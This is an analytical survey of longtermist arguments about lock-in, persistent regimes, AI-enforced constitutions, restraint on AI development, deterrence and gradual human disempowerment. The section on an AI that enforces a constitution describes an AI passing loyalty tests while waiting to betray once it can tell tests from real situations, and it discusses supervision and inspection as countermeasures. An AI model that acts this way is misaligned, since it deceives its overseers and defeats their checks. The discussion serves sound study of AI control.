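The number of groups matters. Suppose 10,000 equal groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of producing valorium. Their total share will almost certainly be close to 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Since extinction has a value of zero, outcomes would still form two clusters. But an action that raised each group's chance to 20 per cent would double the value of the upper cluster, and Dichotomy rules out such actions. If the groups shared a culture or an AI adviser, their chances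 would not be independent, and their total share could vary much more.

The other objection is that people should be unsure which of these theories is true. Someone who gives equal weight to a theory with two sharp clusters and one that spreads value evenly from 0 to 1 should put 40 per cent of their probability between 0.1 and 0.9. A defender could answer that the theory with valorium matters more because it makes the best futures far better. This answer proves too much, because a theory on which valorium was a hundred times better still would matter even more, unless it were also a hundred times less likely, and so on without limit.

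### A weaker version

Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a page of his Effective Altruism Forum posts, objects that MacAskill and Assadi chose an implausibly strong form of Dichotomy to attack. He finds a weaker form more appealing, in which most things that could become permanently fixed and steer civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. These would then be existential catastrophes themselves, so people following Maxipok would already aim to prevent them.

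One way to test this is with a toy model from *No Easy Eutopia*, which treats the value of the future as a product of independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. Suppose a lock-in fixes some of these factors at random. The table shows how often a harmful lock-in leaves less than a tenth of the value, depending on how those factors would otherwise have turned out.

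| Factors fixed | If they would otherwise have been perfect | If they would otherwise have been random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 29% |
| 7 | 99% | 54% |

The weaker version fails for lock-ins that fix only one or two features, such as a rule about who owns distant planets. It holds up better for a constitution that settles nearly everything at once. For lock-ins of intermediate scope, it holds only if civilisation would otherwise have got those features almost entirely right, which is close to the disputed claim that good societies converge. The percentages depend on values being evenly spread, but the scope of a lock-in and what would have happened without it matter even if they are not.

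### Stability and value

The debate over Dichotomy concerns how value is distributed across futures. How many regimes can last is a separate question about dynamics.

Even without any judgement of value, the number of stable states need not match the number of clusters an observer would see. *Discovering stochastic dynamical equations from biological time series data* (2022) compares a model with two stable equilibria and a model with only one. Both produce two peaks, the second because the strength of the noise varies with the state of the system. A simple equation of the second kind is:

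d*x* = −*x* d*t* + √(2(1 − *x*²)) d*W*

Without noise, *x* would always return to 0. The noise is strongest at 0 and fades towards −1 and 1, so the system spends half its time beyond ±0.71.

Two clusters can also appear while everything is heading for the same final state. *The Origins of Transient Bimodality* (Öcal, Sukys and colleagues, 2026) shows that this tends to happen when the starting time of a change varies a lot compared with how long the change takes. For example, many civilisations might each wait a random time, 100 years on average, before a transition that lasts five years on average and always leads to the same final regime. If both times are exponentially distributed, after 69 years about 50 per cent have not started, 3 per cent are in transition and 47 per cent have finished. Someone who surveyed them then might wrongly infer two permanent outcomes.

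The table defines a regime by who holds power. Judging how good a regime is takes a separate step, because different regimes can be equally good, and the same regime can be good or bad depending on its ruler's aims.

| Possible futures | Lasting regimes | Distribution of value |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or a civilisation that converges on the best way to live | Two | Two peaks |
| Extinction, or a permanent dictator whose aims could be anything | Two | A peak at zero and an even spread above it |
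| Ten permanent political orders, five nearly worthless and five nearly ideal | Ten | Two peaks |
| Many permanent ways of dividing space between good and bad rulers | Many | An even spread |

Of the three arguments for Dichotomy, only convergence is about how societies change. An upper limit on value or the existence of valorium could put many different regimes in the same cluster without making any of them more stable. Refuting Dichotomy therefore would not settle whether only two regimes can last. Even if only two can, that would not justify Maxipok. In the second row, for example, avoiding extinction guarantees a dictatorship, and the main open question is who the dictator will be.

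## Lock-in: whether AI could make a regime permanent

A permanent dictatorship would have to avoid everything that has ended dictatorships so far. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, new technology that favours new values, and internal rebellion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all these causes. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, so the argument doesn't require superintelligence. The paper mainly argues that such stability is feasible, and says much less about how likely anyone is to establish it.

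### What lock-in means

On their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction would be a lock-in event, and so would the moment when independent groups had sent settlers in so many directions that nobody could ever coordinate them again.

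Ord had described lock-in as the point at which key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. This leaves open who would be trying to change them. AI systems designed to dislike some reform might be able to carry it out but never do so. Finnveden and colleagues count this as lock-in because the outcome is predictable. They admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a ruler who rashly locks in his first idea from a society that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

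MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* he prefers the title's term to "lock-in". "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, but in the cases that worry him most, powerful people could change society and won't. There is also no sharp line between lock-in and weaker effects of history. Persistent path-dependence covers any effect that might easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. For example, it could matter for ever whether the United States or China became the dominant power, even if the winner's system of government later changed dramatically.

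An older concept is the *persistent state*. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines it as a set of states such that, if the world enters it, the world stays there for an extremely long time on average. An earlier draft used the term "attractor states", but the published definition doesn't require the world to return after a disturbance. A long-lasting state that was inevitable all along is persistent even though no event locked it in. Lock-in can also happen without persistence, since a contest between two future hegemons could lock in much about the future without leading to any unchanging state.

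The definition of a persistent state also relies on average lifetime, which can mislead. If 999 of every 1,000 regimes collapsed within a decade and the other lasted a billion years, the average lifetime would be about a million years, and such regimes would count as persistent.

### An AI that enforces a constitution

MacAskill describes the central mechanism by which a world government, or a single dominant power, might try to preserve a constitution indefinitely. The government trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it, then gives the AGI the means to do so. The AGI might govern directly, or every military and police AI might obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AGI and stop anyone from building disloyal systems. The government stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. It also regularly reloads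 the original to check whether later versions still have the same goals, which MacAskill compares to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what they meant by the US Constitution.

The constitution could be very detailed. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined, but an AGI could discuss difficult cases at length with the founders before they handed over power.

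Storing an AGI's goals unchanged is easier than keeping them unchanged while it governs. Digital error correction makes random damage to the data extremely unlikely to survive, and libraries already preserve electronic journals with LOCKSS, a system that keeps many copies and checks them against one another. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* states that the goal of such a system "is to prevent change". But unlike an archived article, an AGI that governs has to learn about new situations, and its goals could change even if it processes new information correctly.

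Finnveden and colleagues suggest several protections against this drift. The institution could often reset its AI systems to a version it had already tested. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies and give each the same evidence in a different order, to check whether the order, which should be irrelevant, influenced their verdicts. If a subject kept causing disagreement, the institution could keep its AI systems away from that subject, and in the extreme case it could halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

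An AI that wanted to betray the regime could pass loyalty tests and wait for a real opportunity, if it could tell the two apart. The LOCKSS designers warn of a similar strategy, in which an attacker builds up a record of good behaviour in unimportant exchanges and then exploits it in an important one. Finnveden and colleagues reply that testers as capable as the AI would notice and could remove the clues that gave a test away. They concede that some situations are easy to recognise but infeasible to simulate. For those, the institution would need extra supervision or a way to inspect the AI's internal computations, which they think it could more likely than not develop eventually if it were willing to make large sacrifices.

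The founders would also have to give the AGI the right goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think this version of the problem is easier than the usual one. Human-level AI would be enough, and roughly correct goals might be acceptable. The institution could also use slow and expensive methods because it could forbid competing systems, but only if it were already dominant.

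### What the other mechanisms would remove

A regime may end because its aims drift, because something outside disrupts it, or because the people in charge decide to give it up. Most proposed lock-in mechanisms address only some of these causes.

| Mechanism | Internal drift | Outside shocks | Will to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enforced constitution | Lower | Lower, if the AI controls the armed forces | Matters less, because the AI decides |
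| Immortal rulers | Lower between generations | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Designed successors | Lower | Unchanged | Lower |
| Self-modification | Lower or higher | Unchanged | Lower, if people fix their own wishes |
| Technological maturity | Slightly lower | Lower | Unchanged |
| Global hegemony | Unchanged | Lower | Possibly lower |
| Strong defence | Unchanged | Lower | Unchanged |

An immortal ruler would not need a successor. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who copied his mind until the Politburo, the army and the police consisted entirely of Stalins. However, Finnveden and colleagues point out that people are partly selfish, so copies of one person could fight one another.

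The historical evidence on succession is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

A regime that designed its successors could remove the will to leave more directly. A ruler who could choose the preferences of every new citizen, human or digital, would not need to spy on them. The same power could entrench values even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and newcomers with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop once each generation chooses the values of the next.

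If people could modify their own minds, they could lock in their own beliefs and desires. A zealot might make his faith immune to evidence, or make himself want both to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to.

Society reaches technological maturity when it has made every major invention. After that, no new weapon or medium could upset the existing order, and MacAskill expects advanced prediction to prevent most surprises from nature. Global hegemony removes conquest and competition. A global dictator might still give up power or reconsider, but MacAskill considers this less likely when nobody can force the dictator to answer an argument.

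Strong defence can preserve a balance among many powers instead of a single ruler. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers learned how to overcome them. But if star systems turn out to be permanently easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them for as long as they liked. A rule for dividing up space would then be enough to create lock-in, even if nobody wanted to control the future.

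The mechanisms are much stronger in combination. Suppose drift, conquest and voluntary reform each had a 1 per cent chance a year of ending a regime. The regime would last about 33 years on average. If immortality removed drift completely, the average would rise to 50 years, and if a hegemon also removed conquest, it would rise to 100. Even if a regime eliminates two of these causes completely, the third still limits how long it lasts.

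### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime would not need all these powers at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can probably hold power for 10 years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls the point at which this becomes self-sustaining *lock-in escape velocity*. Finnveden and colleagues note that a regime could spread the resources needed for stability over time, develop the technology as it went, and decide gradually which values to preserve. There might then be no identifiable date of lock-in.

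Whether this process makes a regime permanent depends on how the chance of failure changes from one term to the next. The table compares a regime that has a 5 per cent chance of failing in every term with one whose chance starts at 5 per cent and halves each term.

| Terms completed | Years in power | Still in power, 5% risk every term | Still in power, risk halving each term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 86% | 91% |
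| 10 | 10,230 | 60% | 90% |
| 17 | 1.3 million | 42% | 90% |
| 27 | 1.3 billion | 25% | 90% |
| No limit | For ever | 0 | 90% |

In the first case, each term is twice as long as the last, and the regime has a 95 per cent chance of completing it. The yearly risk falls as the terms grow longer, but the risks still add up without limit, so the regime is certain to end. Its average lifetime is nevertheless infinite, because the terms lengthen faster than the chance of reaching them shrinks. Such a regime would easily qualify as a persistent state, but not an absorbing one. To be permanent, a regime must become better at surviving whole terms, even as they grow to millions of years.

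MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity. He suggests that the American founders might turn out to have done so, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI then enforces institutions based on their ideas.

MacAskill's overall estimate is more moderate than these scenarios suggest. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. Suppose the future will be either good or bad, with equal probability. If events this century cut the variance by a third, they might move the chance of a good future from 50 per cent to either 79 or 21 per cent. That would be a very large effect for one century, but two thirds of the variance would remain. The one-third figure is MacAskill's personal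 judgement, and he gives no calculation for it.

### Ten copies and one shared danger

Suppose an institution has ten sites, each holding everything needed to rebuild the whole institution. Each site has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in any year, and the surviving sites replace any lost ones before the next year begins. If the losses are independent, the chance that all ten sites are destroyed in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The institution would last 10²⁰ years on average, which is billions of times the age of the universe.

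Now add a danger that destroys all ten sites at once, with a chance of one in a million a year.

| Number of sites | Mean lifetime, independent losses only | Mean lifetime with the shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 100 years |
| 2 | 10,000 years | 9,900 years |
| 3 | 1 million years | 500,000 years |
| 4 | 100 million years | 990,000 years |
| 10 | 10²⁰ years | 1 million years |

Copies beyond the fourth site add almost nothing, just as extra animals do little for a population facing a disaster that could kill them all.

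A shared danger can greatly shorten the institution's lifetime even if it isn't certain to destroy every site. Suppose that in one year out of 10,000, each site has a 50 per cent chance of destruction. This raises the average yearly risk to a single site from 1 to 1.005 per cent, an increase too small to detect in any realistic record. But the chance of losing all ten sites in such a year is about one in 1,000, so the institution's mean lifetime falls from 10²⁰ years to about 10 million.

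Slow repairs also matter, but less. If the institution rebuilt its sites only once a decade, independent losses alone would take about 160 billion years on average to end it.

Finnveden and colleagues recognise that their case for redundancy depends on failures being independent. They consider this a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger events, such as a meteor strike that damages every part of a computer. They then argue that few dangers could reach every site. Ord estimates natural existential risk at one in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million per year, which is the rate in the table. An AI civilisation should face less danger than that, because it would be immune to disease and nuclear power could keep it running through the years of darkness after an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption.

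Dangers that come from the institution's own design may be harder to remove. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since an attack might bring down a centralised world but not a decentralised one. Identical minds are another danger, because a persuasive but false argument that exploited a flaw common to every copy could mislead the supervisors as well as the systems they supervised. Reloading the original AGI reveals later changes, but not a mistake in the original. The institution could use several different designs, but it would then need a way to settle their disagreements.

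If the institution spread to other stars, distant copies could check one another only after years of delay. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that separated branches could carry the same rules for settling differences when they met.

The three are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because it is compatible with complete stagnation. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. A stagnant society could not last that long on Earth, because the Sun will kill all complex life here within one to two billion years. To survive, it would first have to develop space travel and accept the changes that came with it.

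On this account, lock-in is an extreme form of metastability. Copies, checks and armies can suppress ordinary failures so thoroughly that the only ones left are those that affect all the safeguards at once. The rate of these shared failures determines whether the regime lasts a thousand years or a billion, and the regime would be absorbing only if that rate were zero.

### Drift, rivals and changes of mind

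The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor power. Firms, cities and nations can in principle live for ever, yet their values often change greatly, and individual people change theirs within a lifetime. Software is also immortal, but it "consistently rots".

These examples lack the protections described above, which partly answers the objection. A city, for instance, cannot restore its founders from a backup to inspect the current council. But software also tends to fail because the systems around it change, which a backup does not prevent. A regime could avoid this problem by freezing its surroundings too, but it would then stagnate. It could instead keep revising its AI, but the revisions could introduce drift.

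Self-modification could speed up change instead of stopping it. People who can edit their own desires may experiment, and those who stay adaptable may outcompete those who don't. If an adaptable group grows just 0.1 per cent a year faster than a frozen one, its size relative to the frozen group rises about 22,000-fold in 10,000 years. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a coalition that already dominates and can make any number of loyal AI systems would not let a rival grow that much. They also expect AI systems to be about equally competent whatever their goals, so some values would no longer spread just because they were useful. The first answer again requires a hegemon, or at least defences that a faster-growing rival cannot overcome.

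Hanson doubts that a hegemon will appear. Of the scenarios MacAskill mentions, he thinks only an AI that rapidly becomes more capable than everyone else combined seems remotely able to produce one, and he has long been sceptical of that. MacAskill's later essay argues more broadly that if AI makes capabilities grow at an accelerating rate, a country or alliance with a small lead could soon have a decisive one. Finnveden and colleagues' claim about feasibility does not depend on such a lead, since a large enough part of the world could agree to set up the institution.

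Even a ruler of the whole Earth might eventually meet aliens. Hanson expects competition from them in roughly a billion years and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden and colleagues largely agree, estimating that first contact is probably billions of years away, and they deliberately count value lock-in even if it ends after millions of years. If no alien power could invade occupied territory, lock-in could continue even after contact. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space should put each small cluster of galaxies out of reach of the rest, and an institution that controlled its whole cluster by then would never meet an outsider again. The possibility of aliens is therefore a strong objection to literal permanence, but it hardly affects the next million years.

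Rulers may also change their minds, and no barrier prevents this if they keep full control. MacAskill answers that they will usually want to stay in power, because power helps with almost any aim, and that immortality gives even selfish rulers a reason to plan for the distant future. This is a better explanation of why they would hold on to power than of why they would keep the same values. The constitutional AGI is a stronger answer, because the founders' later doubts would not affect it. But rulers who foresaw such doubts might refuse to create it. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost no one would want an institution whose goal they could not later change.

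An institution can also resist every change except the kinds its founders endorse, such as changes made by vote or after long moral reflection. That would lock in the procedure but not its results.

### Whether effects wash out

Greaves and MacAskill use the term *washing-out hypothesis* for the claim that the expected difference between our options shrinks so quickly over time that the near future usually matters most. They accept that this is true of some decisions. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models washing-out with random *nullifying events*, after which the state of the world no longer depends on what people did earlier.

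Suppose an action raises the probability of a better state by *p*, the better state is worth *v* more each year, and nullifying events occur at a constant rate *r*. The chance that no such event has happened by time *t* is e^(−*rt*). If *v* is constant and there is no final date, the expected gain is *pv*/*r*.

Tarsney uses the model to compare a million dollars spent on reducing existential risk with health programmes that would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. He makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the money raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by only two in 100 trillion, and a surviving civilisation on Earth produces six billion years of healthy life annually. The expected gain is 0.00012 healthy years for each year that the effect lasts. The effect has to last about 83 million years on average to match the health programmes, so *r* must be below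 about 1.2 in 100 million a year. If civilisation instead settles the stars, *v* grows with time, and *r* only has to be below about 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years.

The ten-site institution with a shared danger of one in a million a year falls between these thresholds. Spending the same money for the same tiny chance of improving such an institution, with equal value at stake, would be worthwhile in the space-settlement case but not on Earth. The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the spending changed the probability by one in ten billion and the value on Earth were a hundred times as great, Tarsney's threshold for the Earth-bound case would rise to 0.006 a year.

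In the model, a regime can also last much longer than the effect of having created it. Suppose a good constitution, once in force, has a one in a million chance of ending each year. If people fail to adopt it now, they have a one in 1,000 chance each year of adopting it later. Acting now then makes a difference for only about 1,000 years on average, because the world would probably have reached the same constitution anyway. Acting now has a lasting effect only if the situation without the constitution is also persistent.

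Tarsney suspects that reforms of institutions and values are easier to undo, or to achieve later, than the prevention of extinction. This is plausible for ordinary reforms, and history supports it. MacAskill replies that past upheaval need not continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The mechanisms he describes would lower *r* for institutions in particular. A reform made today could still lose its effect before any of those mechanisms existed, unless it influenced who controlled them.

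Finnveden and colleagues add that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering some highly stable state, it will eventually enter one. This resembles the argument that humanity must end in extinction or lasting security, but it allows as many final outcomes as there are stable states. Both arguments have the same weakness, which is that the yearly chance might shrink. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if all such states became permanently very unlikely, some stabilising change must already have happened. For example, a world that reliably prevented every group from entrenching itself would be stable in that respect.

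Someone would have to keep preventing lock-in. Hanson quotes MacAskill acknowledging a "lock-in paradox", in which people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill favours a long period of reflection before any irreversible choice, and rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to enforce such measures could impose one set of values on everyone, and would probably do so much faster than competition would. Finnveden and colleagues concede that an institution designed to stay open to voting or moral reflection might need some of the same tools as one designed to enforce a fixed ideology.

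## Intermediate regimes: restraint, rivalry and gradual loss of human influence

Few people who propose rules for AI expect them to be permanent. A treaty or a standoff between rival states needs to last only until something better replaces it, though it may fail long before then. Current debate centres on four such conditions: agreed restraint on AI development, mutual deterrence between states, slow adoption of AI as an ordinary technology, and a gradual loss of human influence. To judge how durable each is, we need to know what restores it after a disturbance, what slowly weakens it, and how it would end.

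### Restraint that need not be permanent

Bostrom argued that a decision to stop research could hold technology at a permanent plateau only if relinquishment were "global and permanent". Most proposals have a much easier test to pass. A temporary regime has to cover only the developers who could break it soon enough to matter.

Suppose 20 developers could break a limit on AI training and each has a 5 per cent chance of trying in any year, or one attempt a year on average between them. For the limit to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, enforcers could let only about one attempt in 14,000 succeed. For an even chance of lasting 20 years, they could let one in 29 succeed. If only three developers could break the limit, enforcers could let almost one in four succeed and still have an even chance of keeping it for 20 years.

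Enforcement restores the restraint regime after a breach. The regime ends when a breach goes uncorrected for so long that the other parties stop complying too. It weakens as more developers become able to break the limit and as breaches bring an advantage sooner. Inspectors who need six months to find and stop a secret project can protect the limit if the project takes two years to give its owner a decisive lead, but not if it takes three months.

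Amodei, who heads one of the companies his proposal would bind, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. His plan would therefore slow development without limiting how capable AI eventually becomes.

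Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

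The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations separate us from AI that nobody can stop, the waits add up to 84 days. With 90-day waits, the total is about a year and a half. Both figures overestimate the delay because they assume that no progress happens during the waits.

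But a waiting period slows development proportionally more as self-improvement speeds up. A 14-day wait adds about 8 per cent to a generation that would take six months, and 47 per cent to one that would take a month. If each model needs its predecessor's help, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year. A 14-day wait allows up to 26, which supports Häggström's verdict. Neither rule limits how much more capable each generation may be. The agency's power to lengthen the wait could therefore matter more than the initial figure, because the agency could tie the delay to how far safeguards had fallen behind.

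Competition weakens restraint of this kind. Häggström complains that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless rivals do the same, and The Straits Times attributes the shorter wait partly to pressure from investors. Outside evaluators offer only limited protection. Amodei has compared them to banking supervisors, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banking supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties.

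Amodei believes competition can also promote safety. When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a leading company draws its rivals into the race to superintelligence at the same time. Reputation can spread a practice that has few drawbacks for a company, but it seems much less able to sustain one that makes the company lose its lead.

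Overlapping laws could make restraint more durable, because repealing one would leave the others in force. Amodei would let American states set stricter rules than a federal law in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm caused by their negligence even if they complied with the federal law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

### How quickly others catch up

If restraint binds only the leading companies, it can last about as long as their lead. A rough measure of that lead is how far behind open-weight models are, since anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

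Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for hacking and related skills. Mozilla also estimated that the length of task models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about 11 months, but Mozilla notes that it reopens with each cycle of releases.

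If the closed companies had stopped on 3 December and Kimi's developer had matched their previous pace, it would have caught up with their public models in about three months. In practice it might take longer, because the leaders probably have stronger unreleased models and followers may slow down without a better model to learn from. Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China, such as controls on chip exports, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Judging by the lag figures, this advantage seems to be a few months for published models.

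Open-weight releases also put some capabilities beyond the control of any later agreement, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Governments could still limit larger training runs, which need many chips in one place, so restraint on more capable models can continue even after restraint on current ones has failed.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival states could also restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by covert means or cyberattacks if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. Each state expects this response and so does not try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers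 are already in this standoff.

The threat of sabotage directly restrains any rival that pulls ahead, and it doesn't require rivals to trust each other. But it doesn't restrain rivals that advance together, so their capabilities can keep rising until the balance that worked at a lower level no longer works.

Anything that makes a project harder to detect or attack weakens the standoff. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, points out that nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply once their weights are public. He thinks traditional treaties may be too slow for AI. More efficient training methods would also weaken the standoff by letting a state make its bid with fewer and smaller data centres.

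The standoff could end because a bid succeeds before anyone stops it, or because states attack a project they mistake for a bid and start a war. Reducing one of these dangers can increase the other. Suppose some state makes a bid every ten years on average, and sabotage fails to stop one in five. Suppose also that states attack over a false alarm every 20 years, and one such attack in ten causes a major war. The standoff then lasts 40 years on average. If states become quicker to attack, so that they miss half as many bids but act on four times as many false alarms, the average falls to 33 years.

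Better information can reduce both kinds of error, so inspections would help deterrence as well as restraint. More rivals would make errors more likely, because five states form ten pairs that can misjudge each other, while two states form only one.

Makrehchi counts nuclear weapons among the upheavals that institutions eventually absorbed, because ordinary life went on under deterrence and treaties. But the survival of nuclear deterrence so far is weak evidence that it is durable. Even if its average lifetime were only 40 years, it would have had a 13 per cent chance of surviving the 81 years since 1945.

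### AI as an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, however fast the models improve. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and adoption depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Electric motors, for example, brought factories little benefit until owners redesigned buildings and working practices around them, which took decades.

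Slow adoption doesn't by itself make a regime, because friction delays a change without reversing it. With friction alone, the ordinary-technology world would be a long transient that ended once adoption was complete. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, and they want institutions to become better at absorbing failures. These changes could stabilise that world. If accidents lead to tighter control, and control improves faster than AI spreads, people could stay in charge even after adoption is complete.

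Makrehchi offers five tests of whether AI is still following this ordinary path:

- Simple trends still predict how well models perform.
- AI systems do not improve themselves without human oversight.
- Audits and incident reports reduce harm faster than it grows.
- Computing power, energy and data still limit progress.
- Labour markets, schools and the law can adapt within years and are not overwhelmed within months.

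Only the tests of audits and of social adaptation measure the feedback that would keep people in charge. Progress could be predictable and limited by energy supplies, yet still move faster than institutions can respond.

The evidence on self-improvement is changing quickly. Amodei says that AI cannot yet build its successors without human intervention and understanding, but may be able to in the near future. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help. On that estimate, the feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI is getting stronger, though it still includes people.

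Makrehchi also points out that writing, the printing press, industrialisation and the internet all disrupted societies, and that institutions eventually adapted each time. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to AI, provided the conditions that made earlier adaptation possible still hold. In each case, economies and governments continued to need human workers.

### Losing influence by degrees

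*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people lose control although no AI ever seizes it. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they benefit from keeping people alive and reasonably content. AI that replaces people weakens both their ability to steer these systems and the systems' dependence on them.

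In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Consumers get most of their money from work, so if AI took over that work, they would lose much of their power to decide what the economy produces, unless governments redistributed income. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that did not. People and employers also stop investing in skills that they think machines will soon have, which leaves fewer people with those skills and makes the machines more necessary.

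Politics and culture could add to the pressure. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to give its citizens a say. AI could also give governments much more influence over what people believe, making it harder for citizens to organise. Companies that gain from replacing people could spend some of their profits on changing laws and public opinion, and the new laws could increase those profits.

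Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while directing a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The relative kind is harder to notice, since the economy appears to be thriving. Bostrom mentions a similar problem that Jared Diamond calls "creeping normalcy", in which people accept a harm that arrives in small steps hidden among ordinary fluctuations, though they would have resisted it if it had come all at once.

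### Damage that accumulates

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another slow process, but one that ends abruptly. Under her accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption. These interact and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the usual "decisive" picture, in which a single overwhelming event causes the catastrophe.

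The two slow accounts end differently. Kulveit and colleagues fear a future in which the economy keeps working, perhaps better than ever, but for purposes that have little to do with people. In Kasirzadeh's account, the economy breaks down. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both under "gradual loss of control". It defines this category by weakening resilience and a critical event, but illustrates it with the loss of jobs and income, which can happen without such an event.

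In the landscape picture, the harms Kasirzadeh describes lower the ridge around the present valley until an ordinary shock can push society over it. Because the waiting time depends exponentially on the height of the ridge, a few modest harms can together shorten it sharply. Suppose society would otherwise last 10,000 years on average, and each harm lowers the ridge by a tenth of its original height, which divides the expected lifetime by 2.7. Five such harms, none of which would look existential on its own, would reduce it to about 67 years.

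But societies also repair damage. If one such harm occurs every year and people repair a fifth of the remaining damage each year, the ridge settles at half its original height. The accumulative hypothesis therefore depends on how fast harms occur compared with repairs. Kasirzadeh leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work, so her account identifies a possible danger but not how near it is.

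### Whether people would push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts include feedback that reinforces the danger but none that counteracts it. He finds it implausible that societies would slide towards catastrophe without noticing, organising and fighting over what to do.

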